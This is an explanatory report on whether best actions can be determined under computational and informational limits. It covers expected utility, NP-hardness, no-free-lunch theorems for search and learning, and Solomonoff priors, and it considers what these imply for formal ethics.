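# Whether the best action can be determined across broad classes of problems under limits of computation and information

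## What it means to determine the best action

In decision theory, an action is best if no other available action scores higher on a stated measure of value. Philosophers and economists ask what makes an action best for an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program) that is unsure what each choice will lead to. Computer scientists ask whether a mechanical procedure could find that action, and in how many steps. Some no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average over a suitable set of problems, and others show that every method fails on some problem that another method solves. Other theorems show that for some classes of problems no program can compute the best action, and that for many more, if a widely believed conjecture is true, no program can always do so quickly. Some writers conclude that telling right from wrong in complex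 situations is beyond formal reasoning, which follows explicit rules as a proof or a program does. Whether that follows depends on which problems a theorem covers and what the agent already knows about the problem it faces.

### The parts of a decision problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard model with someone who is planning a long walk and wondering whether to take an umbrella. The walker has two *acts*, taking it and leaving it. There are two *states*, meaning things outside the walker's control that affect the result: rain or no rain. Each act combined with each state gives an *outcome*. To get from there to a choice, the walker needs a probability for each outcome given each act, and a number for how good each outcome is, its *utility*. The *expected utility* of an act is then the average of its possible utilities,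 with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The walker would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it would be better. The choice changes because the gaps between the utilities are different. In the first case, leaving the umbrella risks losing 5 for a chance of gaining 5, and the loss is more likely. In the second, it risks losing 2 for a chance of gaining 4. An agent who knows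 only how the outcomes rank may therefore not know enough to choose.

Utility need not measure self-interest. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took it to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure preference, including a preference for giving one's money away, and the philosopher John Broome reads it as objective betterness. A moral theory can therefore use the same arithmetic, so theorems about computing best actions might bear on ethics.

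### One trip, every map, one city

A *problem instance* is one fully specified decision problem, such as finding the quickest way from a driver's home to the station on a particular map with particular travel times. A *problem class* is the set of instances that a theorem or a method's guarantee covers. For a route planner, the class could be all possible maps, including maps on which travel times follow no pattern and a road that heads towards the station is no more likely than any other to lead there.

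An agent's *environment* is the process it actually faces, which returns observations and outcomes in response to its actions and so produces a stream of instances. A driver's environment is one city with its traffic, rather than all possible maps. In that city, main roads tend to be faster than alleys, and a bridge that was shut yesterday is probably shut today.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations, such as "take the bridge unless it was shut yesterday". A *prior* is a probability distribution over possible problems or environments that the agent holds before seeing any data. A newcomer who assumes that main roads are probably faster has a partial prior. Giving every possible map the same probability is also a prior.

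*Regret* is how much less total reward an agent gets than a stated comparison policy would have. If the newcomer takes 40, 34 and 30 minutes on the first three mornings, and the bridge would have taken 30 minutes each time, the regret relative to always using the bridge is 14 minutes. Relative to always using a tunnel route that takes 25 minutes, it is 29 minutes, so a regret figure is meaningful only if the comparison policy is stated.

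### Four questions inside one

Asking whether the best action can be determined combines four questions: whether a best action exists, whether the available information is enough to identify it, whether any algorithm can find it, and whether an algorithm can find it in time. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next.

If there are finitely many options and each has a utility, at least one has the highest utility. Several may tie, as when both acts are worth exactly 5 with the first set of umbrella utilities and an even chance of rain. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. A person who can name any whole number and receive that many coins has no best choice, because there is always a larger number. Some values may also be impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility that there is no good answer to whether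 an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, although assigning each a utility forces an answer. A companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the theory: unbounded value, incommensurable goods, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities.

Suppose the walker has only an imprecise probability of rain, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving the umbrella is then worth between 4 and 6, and taking it is worth 5, so further calculation can't show which is better. The walker needs either a better forecast or an extra rule for choosing when probabilities are imprecise. A claim that nobody can know the best action might refer to the act that is best on the evidence or to the act that turns out best, and these can differ. If someone takes the umbrella at a 60% chance of rain and the day turns out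 sunny, they chose well but got 5, when leaving it would have given 10.

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine could follow without using judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some mathematical problems are unsolvable, contrary to what the mathematician David Hilbert had believed. Turing's example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. He proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, however long the algorithm runs. A class of problems is *undecidable* if no algorithm solves every instance correctly. Many instances may still be trivial, such as a program whose only instruction is to print the number 7, which clearly stops.

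That leaves time, which Stenseke (2023) explains with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. A customer can score each ingredient from −10 to +10 and wants the best-tasting salad. If the scores added up, the customer could check each ingredient once and take those with a positive score, so 1,000 ingredients would need 1,000 checks. But sun-dried tomato and pineapple may each score above 9 and taste terrible together. If every combination can have its own taste, the customer has to consider them all to guarantee the best salad. Three ingredients make 7 possible salads, four make 15, and n make 2^n − 1. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take roughly 34 years to consider at one per second.

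Tasting salads faster helps only a little, because each new ingredient doubles the work. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years (Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years is an error). This growth is *exponential*. Growth is *polynomial* when some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps. For 60 ingredients, n³ is 216,000, while 2^60 is more than a billion billion. The search takes this long only because the taste of one salad may reveal nothing about the taste of another. If the tastes followed a pattern, there could be shortcuts.

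Complexity theorists call a problem *tractable* when an algorithm solves it in polynomial time. They normally measure an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it needs on any input of a given size. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, they assign complexity to infinite sets of inputs. Their "problem" is therefore what this report calls a problem class, and a single map with a single start and goal has no complexity in this sense.

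*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which a yes answer comes with evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit each city on a list once and stay within a given distance budget. Anyone shown such a tour can check it by adding up the distances. Finding one is probably harder, because the problem is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all the others.

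Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), describes P versus NP as still open in December 2026 and says he believes the two classes differ. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be met at once. These algorithms are fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that such algorithms don't settle P versus NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still slower than any polynomial. Fortnow adds that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers might work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

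One very large instance shows that the four questions can have different answers. The shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden always existed, the map determined its length, and trying every order would in principle have found it, but would have taken too long. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units, about 72,500 kilometres, in March 2003. By June, according to Eurasia Review, the researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69. They proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest in May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden*. The computation took a total of 84.8 years of processor time, according to the university's log, *SW24978*. For a tour of the whole world, the University of Waterloo still lists only the best route reported so far, which Yuichi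 Nagata shortened by 44 metres in October 2025.

### The argument from these limits to ethics

The conclusion that morality escapes formal treatment has defenders who do not start from theorems. Byers and Schleifer, in Philosophy Now's *Mathematics Morality and Machines*, call the attempt to build a moral machine futile because moral choice involves ambiguity and inner conflict that no one can remove. Stenseke does start from theorems, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is a narrower claim. The version that leans on the theorems for the whole conclusion runs like this:

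1. No procedure finds the best action across all problems.
2. Moral choice in complex settings is such a problem.
3. So right and wrong lie beyond formal reasoning.

Premise 1 combines several results in one sentence. A no-free-lunch theorem compares methods over a set of problems. An NP-hardness result concerns speed on every instance of a class, and undecidability concerns correct answers on every instance with no time limit. "All" means something different in each result, and each bears on a different one of the four questions. The premise could fail if no single reading of it is both true and strong enough to support the rest of the argument. It could also be true but irrelevant if an agent needs a method only for its own environment.

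The trouble with premise 2 is the word "such", because moral choice might mean one dilemma, the dilemmas a person actually meets, or every dilemma anyone could describe. Stenseke separates the general task "do what is moral" from a specific moral problem as a specific theory frames it, and finds it hard to see how anyone could state the general task precisely enough for complexity theory to apply. Specific problems are easier to state precisely. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning (2025)* gives formal versions of two simple moral theories, for planning when both the outcomes and the right theory are uncertain. A defender of the argument is in a slightly awkward position, because they need moral choice to be formal enough for a theorem to cover it but ultimately beyond formal reasoning.

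Premise 2 also depends on how much people already know about morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that to someone who knew nothing about morality, no computation would seem more likely than any other to produce it, and he cites the no-free-lunch theorems. But he denies that anyone is in that position, because a person who can recognise a moral argument already has a starting point, however fallible.

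Even with both premises in place, the step to 3 goes from what a procedure can find to what formal reasoning can reach. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which makes an act right whether or not anyone can work it out, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent uses to choose. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, build a formal model on that pattern. They represent all morally relevant beings as a network, add up welfare across it over the whole future with later welfare counting for less, and define the best intervention as the one with the highest total. They introduce limits on what an agent can compute only after defining the best intervention, and they call the expected loss from falling short "moral regret". If a criterion can be exact while every procedure falls short of it, the step to 3 needs a further premise. Formal reasoning can also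 be useful without finding the optimum. In June 2003, for example, it showed that Helsgaun's tour was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible tour. A defender can reply that a criterion nobody can apply doesn't help anyone tell right from wrong, and that bounds on tours are available only because everyone agrees on how to measure the length of a road.

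## Why no search or learning method is best on every problem

The claim that no procedure finds the best action across all problems is famous in large part because of a theorem about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given size. On that average, a method that moves towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one than a method that moves towards lower values or picks at random. The proof is sound, but people disagree about how relevant it is to real problems, because the average includes every possible way of assigning values to options, and nearly all of those follow no pattern.

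### The search theorem and its proof

A search problem here consists of a finite set of inputs X, a finite set of values Y, and a function f that gives each input a value. The inputs might be routes to the station and the values their travel times in minutes. The searcher doesn't know f and can only learn about it by probing one input at a time and seeing its value. Computer scientists call this *black-box* search. A search method is a rule that uses the full record of earlier probes and their values to pick the next input, so it is a kind of policy.

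Wolpert and Macready count only distinct probes, and they score a method only on the list of values it has found. Computing time doesn't enter into it. They also leave out methods such as branch and bound, which use the costs of partly built solutions. For any two methods a and b, any number of probes m and any list of m values, the theorem is:

Σ P(list | f, m, a) = Σ P(list | f, m, b), summing over all functions f.

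If a method uses no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the functions on which the method produces that list. The theorem then means that this count is the same for every such method.

The proof adds one probe at a time. Whichever input the method probes first, each possible value there is shared by |Y|^(|X|−1) functions, because a function can take any values at the other inputs. The functions that produce a particular list of values after m probes agree on the inputs probed so far and vary freely everywhere else, so an equal share of them has each possible value at the next input, whichever it is. Every list of m + 1 values therefore comes from |Y|^(|X|−m−1) functions, whatever the method. Experience doesn't help here because, across all functions taken together, the values already found carry no information about the rest.

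### Eight functions by hand

There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. Three digits list a function's values in order, so 010 is the function whose only 1 is at the second input. A search succeeds if it finds a 1 within two probes.

| Method | Functions on which it fails | Success over all eight | Success over 100 and 010 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe input 1, then 2 | 000, 001 | 6/8 | 2/2 |
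| Probe input 3, then 1 | 000, 010 | 6/8 | 1/2 |
| Probe input 2, then 3 after a 0 or 1 after a 1 | 000, 100 | 6/8 | 1/2 |

Any other method that probes two distinct inputs also succeeds on exactly six functions, a frequency of 3/4. Which two functions it fails on depends on the method. Using the first value to choose the second input, as the method in the bottom row does, does not change the total.

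In the last column, the searcher knows that there is a single 1 and that it is at the first or second input. Probing those two inputs always succeeds, while probing the third and then the first succeeds half the time. But if 001 goes back into the set, every method again does equally well, finding the 1 in two functions out of three, even though five of the original eight functions are still excluded. So whether ruling out some problems makes one method better than another depends on which problems remain.

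### Performance as a fit between method and problems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts a simple formula at the centre of the subject. For the two-probe task it reads:

probability of success = Σ P(f) × S(f), summing over all functions f.

P(f) is the probability that the searcher faces function f, and S(f) is 1 if the method succeeds on f and 0 if it fails. The method's overall probability of success is the *inner product* of these two lists of values, found by multiplying P(f) by S(f) for each f and adding the results. The S(f) values contain everything relevant about the method and the P(f) values contain everything relevant about the world, with no overlap.

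With the functions in the order 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, the list for "1, then 2" is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the list for "3, then 1" is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If each function has probability 1/8, both methods succeed with probability 6/8. If 001 has probability 0.9 and 010 has probability 0.1, "1, then 2" succeeds with probability 0.1 and "3, then 1" with probability 0.9. Wolpert and Macready also describe each method's list as an arrow. All the arrows have the same length and make the same angle with the arrow for the uniform prior (30 degrees in this example), so they form a cone around it. The arrow for a prior that points in any other direction may be closer to some methods' arrows than to others.

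On this account, years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods that fit the tour problems people want to solve, which are a tiny part of all possible functions. The formula can apply even when the function is fully specified, as it was for the tour of Sweden. Wolpert and Macready think a probability distribution is often the right way to represent ignorance of where the best option lies.

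They also warn that the existence of patterns in an environment doesn't alone favour any method, because the method has to fit those patterns. If the only 1 is always at the third input, the environment is very regular, but a search that checks only the first two inputs will never find it. Critics of the theorem tend to overlook this point.

Even when two methods perform equally well on average, one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many. Wolpert and Macready constructed a case with three inputs and three values in which one method beats the other by two points on one function and never loses by that much on any.

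### Which problem classes make all methods equal

The tie among 001, 010 and 100 follows from a sharper theorem that Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001. As Igel and Toussaint state it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when every function in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if reassigning the values of any function in it among the inputs, in any order, gives a function that is also in the set. The set {001, 010, 100} meets this condition, but {100, 010} does not, because moving the 1 to the third input gives 001.

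With three inputs and two values, there are four smallest closed sets, one for each possible number of 1s: {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110} and {111}. Every other closed set combines some of these, so 2^4 − 1 = 15 of the 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, proves that with |X| inputs and |Y| values, the number of non-empty closed sets is 2^C − 1, where C is the number of ways to choose |X| things from |X| + |Y| − 1. With eight inputs and two values, 511 of roughly 10^77 sets are closed.

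This count alone doesn't show that closed sets rarely come up in practice. It gives every set of functions equal weight, and equal weighting of every function was the assumption that made the original theorem look remote from practice. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and offer a better argument. Suppose the inputs are street corners, the value of a corner is its travel time to the station, and neighbouring corners never differ by as much as the whole range of times in the city. A closed class would also have to contain the city with its times shuffled so that the slowest corner is next to the fastest. The limit on neighbours rules that city out, so the class is not closed. A limit on the number of local minima (inputs with a lower value than all their neighbours) prevents closure in the same way. Such limits are plausible for almost any physical environment, so this argument is much stronger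 than the count.

If a set of problems is not closed under permutation, the only guarantee is that at least two methods differ on at least one performance measure, possibly by very little. Igel and Toussaint call this a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

They also calculate how long search takes when closure holds. If n of the |X| inputs are optimal, any method needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) probes on average to find one. Finding the single best option among a million takes about 500,000 probes, but finding any of the top 10,000 takes about 100. So even in a world with no patterns, where no method is better than any other, a searcher who will accept an option in the top one per cent can usually find one quickly.

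### Unequal probabilities and continuous domains

Methods can tie even when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved that all methods tie if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order have the same probability. For example, suppose a function's values at inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 000 with probability 0.7, and 001, 010 or 100 with probability 0.1 each. Every method that probes two inputs then finds a 1 with probability 0.2. If the last three probabilities change to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 respectively, probing inputs 1 and 2 succeeds with probability 0.25, while probing inputs 3 and 1 succeeds with probability 0.2.

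A prior picked at random has probability zero of meeting the condition exactly, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that nobody should expect it to hold in realistic settings. Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed but denies that this helps anyone choose a method. Averaging over all possible priors with equal weight gives the uniform prior again, so methods that do well under some priors must do badly under others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, answer that this only moves the problem up a level, because giving all priors equal weight also needs justification. They are right, but Wolpert is also right that "the world is not uniform" is too vague to recommend any method. A driver choosing a route, for example, needs to know something more specific, such as that main roads tend to be faster than alleys.

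The original theorem covers finite sets, which is enough for anything that runs on a digital computer. Whether it extends to a continuous domain, such as all the points on a line, depends on which functions we allow. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, credit Auger and Teytaud with showing that there are typically no such theorems on continuous domains, and offer a simpler approach with fewer assumptions. Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, objects that Auger and Teytaud got their result by allowing only *measurable* functions, roughly those regular enough to use in probability theory. Rowe, Vose and Wright had shown that, without that restriction, the theorem holds on domains of any size.

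The two results are compatible. Shuffling the points of a line can turn a measurable function into one that is not measurable, so the set of measurable functions is not closed under permutation. The version restricted to measurable functions seems more relevant to decisions, because an agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities needs functions that have averages.

### From searching to learning

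Wolpert had already published a similar theorem about learning in 1996, and Cullen Schaffer had published a version in 1994. In *supervised learning*, a learner receives correctly labeled examples and must label new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with a breakfast example, in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 2^7 = 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, including "expect more of the same" and "expect a change", gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history.

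The same thing happens if the learner can examine the bowl. Suppose a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six of them. There are four ways the last two could taste. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each label at any unobserved input. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely will therefore treat all labels for an unobserved input as equally likely, however much data it has.

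Wolpert's theorem generalises this to labels that are partly random. If there are two labels, and we average uniformly over all the ways labels might depend on inputs, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data. This holds when each mistake counts as one error, but may not hold under other scoring methods.

The argument resembles the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about *induction*, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. Hume argued that logic can't justify induction, because a pattern can end without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because induction's past success is a reason to rely on it in the future only if induction is already reliable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems correspond only to the part about logic. On their own, the theorems show that nobody can prove by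 mathematics alone that one learner will do better than another. The sceptical conclusion that there are no grounds for preferring any learner also requires Hume's argument about experience.

A version in a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replaces the claim about averages with a claim about individual tasks. For every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4 while another learner makes no errors. The proof still averages over all possible labellings. On average, the learner is wrong half the time on inputs it hasn't seen, and these make up at least half of the total, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its error must therefore be at least 1/4 on at least one labelling. A learner that always outputs this labelling makes no errors on that task.

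The uniform average is used only to prove that a bad case exists, so the argument doesn't depend on all labellings being equally likely. Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion in 1963 without averaging. For any prediction rule that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each outcome is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule is wrong every time, but since a computer can generate the sequence, some other rule predicts it perfectly.

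Some methods can be better than others even if no method is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Gordon Belot in which, for every prediction rule, another succeeds wherever the first does and in some further cases as well.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

*Cross-validation* is a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the part set aside. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who keeps the method that makes the most errors. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each researcher follows a rule that turns data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both. Averaged over all target functions, they do equally well on new cases.

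Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce functions on which the perverse researcher wins, and he finds it hard to imagine a scientist choosing that approach. But he argues that the universal preference for cross-validation must rest on some assumption about the world, which nobody has managed to write down. Similarly, he says that if Professor Smith's search methods have usually beaten Professor Jones's, we can conclude that they will keep doing so only by assuming something about which universes are likely.

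Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this gets the burden of proof wrong. They cite Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform distribution as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. It isn't surprising that all learners are equal in a universe with nothing to learn, and Wolpert hasn't given a reason to think ours is like that. Wolpert answers that he only uses the uniform distribution as a tool and isn't recommending it. This is a fair defence of the claim that every learner fails somewhere, but a less convincing defence of the claim that "anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse", because "as often" only has a meaning once a way of counting is chosen.

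Their other argument concerns what a learning method is. The theorems treat it as a function from data to predictions, but many standard methods also need a *model*, such as a list of candidate rules for labelling cases. *Empirical risk minimisation* takes the data and the list, and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. For a list of N rules and n examples, its expected error is higher than that of the best rule on the list by at most:

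√(ln N / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the bound is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 rules and only 2.6 for a million. It holds whatever distribution the examples come from. A method that picks the rule with the most errors on the examples ends up equally close to the worst rule on the list.

This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, which makes the two methods equal on average. Wolpert measures error only on unseen cases, while the bound covers all cases, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this difference can't be the whole explanation. If cases have 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are under a million examples, the two measures of error differ on average by less than about one in a million. Their own explanation is that under the uniform prior, the best and worst rules on the list are both wrong about half the time, so the method still gets close to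 the best rule but gains nothing from it.

The two bounds also imply that empirical risk minimisation can win by much more than the contrary method can. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the contrary method cannot beat empirical risk minimisation by more than 3.7 percentage points on any distribution. Empirical risk minimisation can beat the contrary method by more than 96 points if the list includes one rule that is always right and one that is always wrong. Their averages can be equal only because nearly all functions are patternless, which makes empirical risk minimisation's big wins extremely rare. Wolpert speculates that an asymmetry of this kind might one day justify cross-validation.

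He also objects that guarantees like these hold the unknown target function fixed and average over data sets that might have turned up, whereas a researcher already has the data and doesn't know the function. To calculate the expected error on new cases given the actual data, the researcher needs a prior over functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald claim only that anyone with reason to think the list contains a good rule also has reason to trust the method that searches the list. They don't claim to supply a prior.

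The guarantee itself assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, call independence a strong assumption and say that drug discovery violates it, because testing is expensive and researchers choose by hand which compounds to test.

The question of what justifies the list remains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption with the claim that every such inference needs the same one. The first claim doesn't imply the second. A driver relies on facts about roads and a doctor on facts about bodies, and neither has to believe in a general principle that nature is uniform. But these local assumptions need support from earlier inferences, which have assumptions of their own, and Sterkenburg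 and Grünwald concede that this leads back to Hume's problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

Wolpert and his critics disagree less than their language suggests. They agree that no fixed rule for making predictions from data does well on every problem, and that good performance depends on assumptions that the data alone don't provide. The stronger claim, that all methods are equally good, depends on weighting all functions equally, and nobody in this debate has given a reason to think that all functions are equally likely in the real world.

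### Recent extensions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how far the theorems apply when the data have some structure. The textbook theorem relies on a task whose examples are spread evenly over many inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) measures this spread with *Rényi entropy*, which is low when a few inputs account for most of the data. If the entropy is known to be low, the examples can't be spread evenly over many inputs, so the textbook theorem no longer applies. The paper then proves a version for uneven distributions.

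*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) applies the no-free-lunch theorem to language models, which sometimes produce false statements known as hallucinations. For a training set of any size m, the proof considers a set of more than 2m possible inputs and shows that every training method must fail on some task. The paper also shows that hallucinations can be made negligibly rare. Both results can hold because the inevitable failures may involve inputs that almost never come up.

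Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that their account is incomplete for deep learning, the method behind language models. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so restricting the candidates to functions it can represent rules out very little. The useful bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions. Whether a general preference for simplicity can be justified is a question about priors.

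*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a more philosophical argument, close to the idea that some choices are beyond formal reasoning. Before any calculation, someone has to choose a *frame*, meaning what to measure and which possibilities to consider. A formal procedure for choosing frames would have to specify what to check and what counts as adequate, so it would itself be a frame that needs justification. The paper calls this a "meta-level no-free-lunch", but also describes formal tools as indispensable.

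Informal judgement doesn't escape the regress. In the counting proofs, a method is any function from data to conclusions, whether or not a computer could run it. If an experienced person's hunches depend only on what that person has observed, they form such a function, and averaged over all possible worlds, those hunches do no better than anyone else's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the theorems don't cover judgement with elements that can't be formalized. Those elements might well explain why an expert does better in practice, but presumably they help because they carry knowledge about the situation. A formal method can use that knowledge too if someone can put it into a model. Some of it may be impossible to write down, but the no-free-lunch theorems provide no evidence either way.

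## Acting in an unknown environment and what a prior can settle

The no-free-lunch theorems treat all functions as equally likely, so the obvious reply is that some are likelier than others. Many researchers follow Occam's razor and give more weight to simple functions, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a precise prior in the 1960s. His prior works remarkably well for an agent that only makes predictions. It also determines a best policy for an agent that has to act, but that policy may do badly in the environment the agent actually faces, and the agent may never find out.

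### Solomonoff's prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most strings of a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million, since no program does much better than listing the flips. Solomonoff's prior gives each hypothesis h that a program can express a weight of about:

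2^(−K(h)).

A hypothesis that needs a 50-bit program gets 1,024 times as much weight as one that needs a 60-bit program. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, explain this weighting by imagining writing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2^(−n), so functions with short programs come up more often. They argue that this is a natural prior for anyone who thinks an unknown computer program generated the problem.

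Suppose a program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and an agent has to guess each bit before seeing it. The agent gives every program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). It considers all the programs that fit the bits so far, and guesses the next bit that has the larger total weight of programs predicting it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, because the programs use a format in which none is the beginning of another, so after m errors at most 2^(−m) is left. The shortest correct program, with a length of K bits, is never eliminated. Its weight of 2^(−K) therefore always remains, so m cannot be greater than K. If that program has 50 bits, the agent makes at most 50 errors, however long the sequence runs.

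In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) cite this bound and discuss its main weakness, K's dependence on the programming language. A translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But that number might be a million, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the early guesses will be good.

### Simple problems can still be hard to search

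Everitt and colleagues show that, once the search space is large enough, Solomonoff's prior gives different probabilities to some functions that have the same values in a different order, so search methods no longer all perform equally well. They use *needle-in-a-haystack* functions, which are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. A short program can describe the function whose needle is at the first input, however large the search space is, but there aren't enough short programs for all the others. With about a million inputs, at least half of these functions need programs of 19 bits or more, and this length increases with the size of the search space. Some needle positions are therefore likelier than others, and a method that checks the likelier ones first has an advantage.

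The advantage may be small. For any computable search method, a short program can simulate the method on every possible function and print one on which it finds the maximum last. The program's length depends on the method but not on the number of inputs, so this worst function has at least a fixed share of the prior for a search space of any size. The expected number of probes needed to find the maximum is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the number of inputs. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this bound, because the fraction may be around 2^(−100) for a method that takes 100 bits to describe. With a million inputs, the bound would be far below one probe.

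They also extend the result to methods that no computer could run. The prior gives the needle functions as a group at least a fixed share of the weight, and when all needles are equally likely, any method must search half the space on average to find one. Needles are simple to describe, since 20 bits can pick out one input in a million, while a patternless function on the same inputs takes about a million bits. They are hard to find because a failed probe rules out only one location. In the prediction task, a wrong guess rules out half of the remaining weight, so simplicity helps a predictor much more than it helps a searcher.

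### How often a predictor should expect to succeed

Whether real problems tend to be simple is partly an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks designed for images could compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields, and that language models were more likely to generate sequences of low complexity even before training, when their weights were random. No algorithm can compute K in general, but a short compressed file proves that K is low, so the compression results are good evidence that the data people collect are much simpler than a uniform prior would predict. They are weaker evidence for Solomonoff's prior in particular, because many other priors also favour simple patterns. People also tend to collect data where they expect to find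 a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than real problems in general.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares the sequences a method can learn to predict with those it can't, without assigning probabilities to either. Prediction looks almost hopeless on this comparison. On the strictest standard, a method succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. The bits up to that point then determine the whole sequence, because the method's own guesses supply the rest. The set of finite strings of bits is *countable*, meaning that they can all be put in a numbered list, so each method succeeds on only countably many sequences. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, so each method fails on uncountably many.

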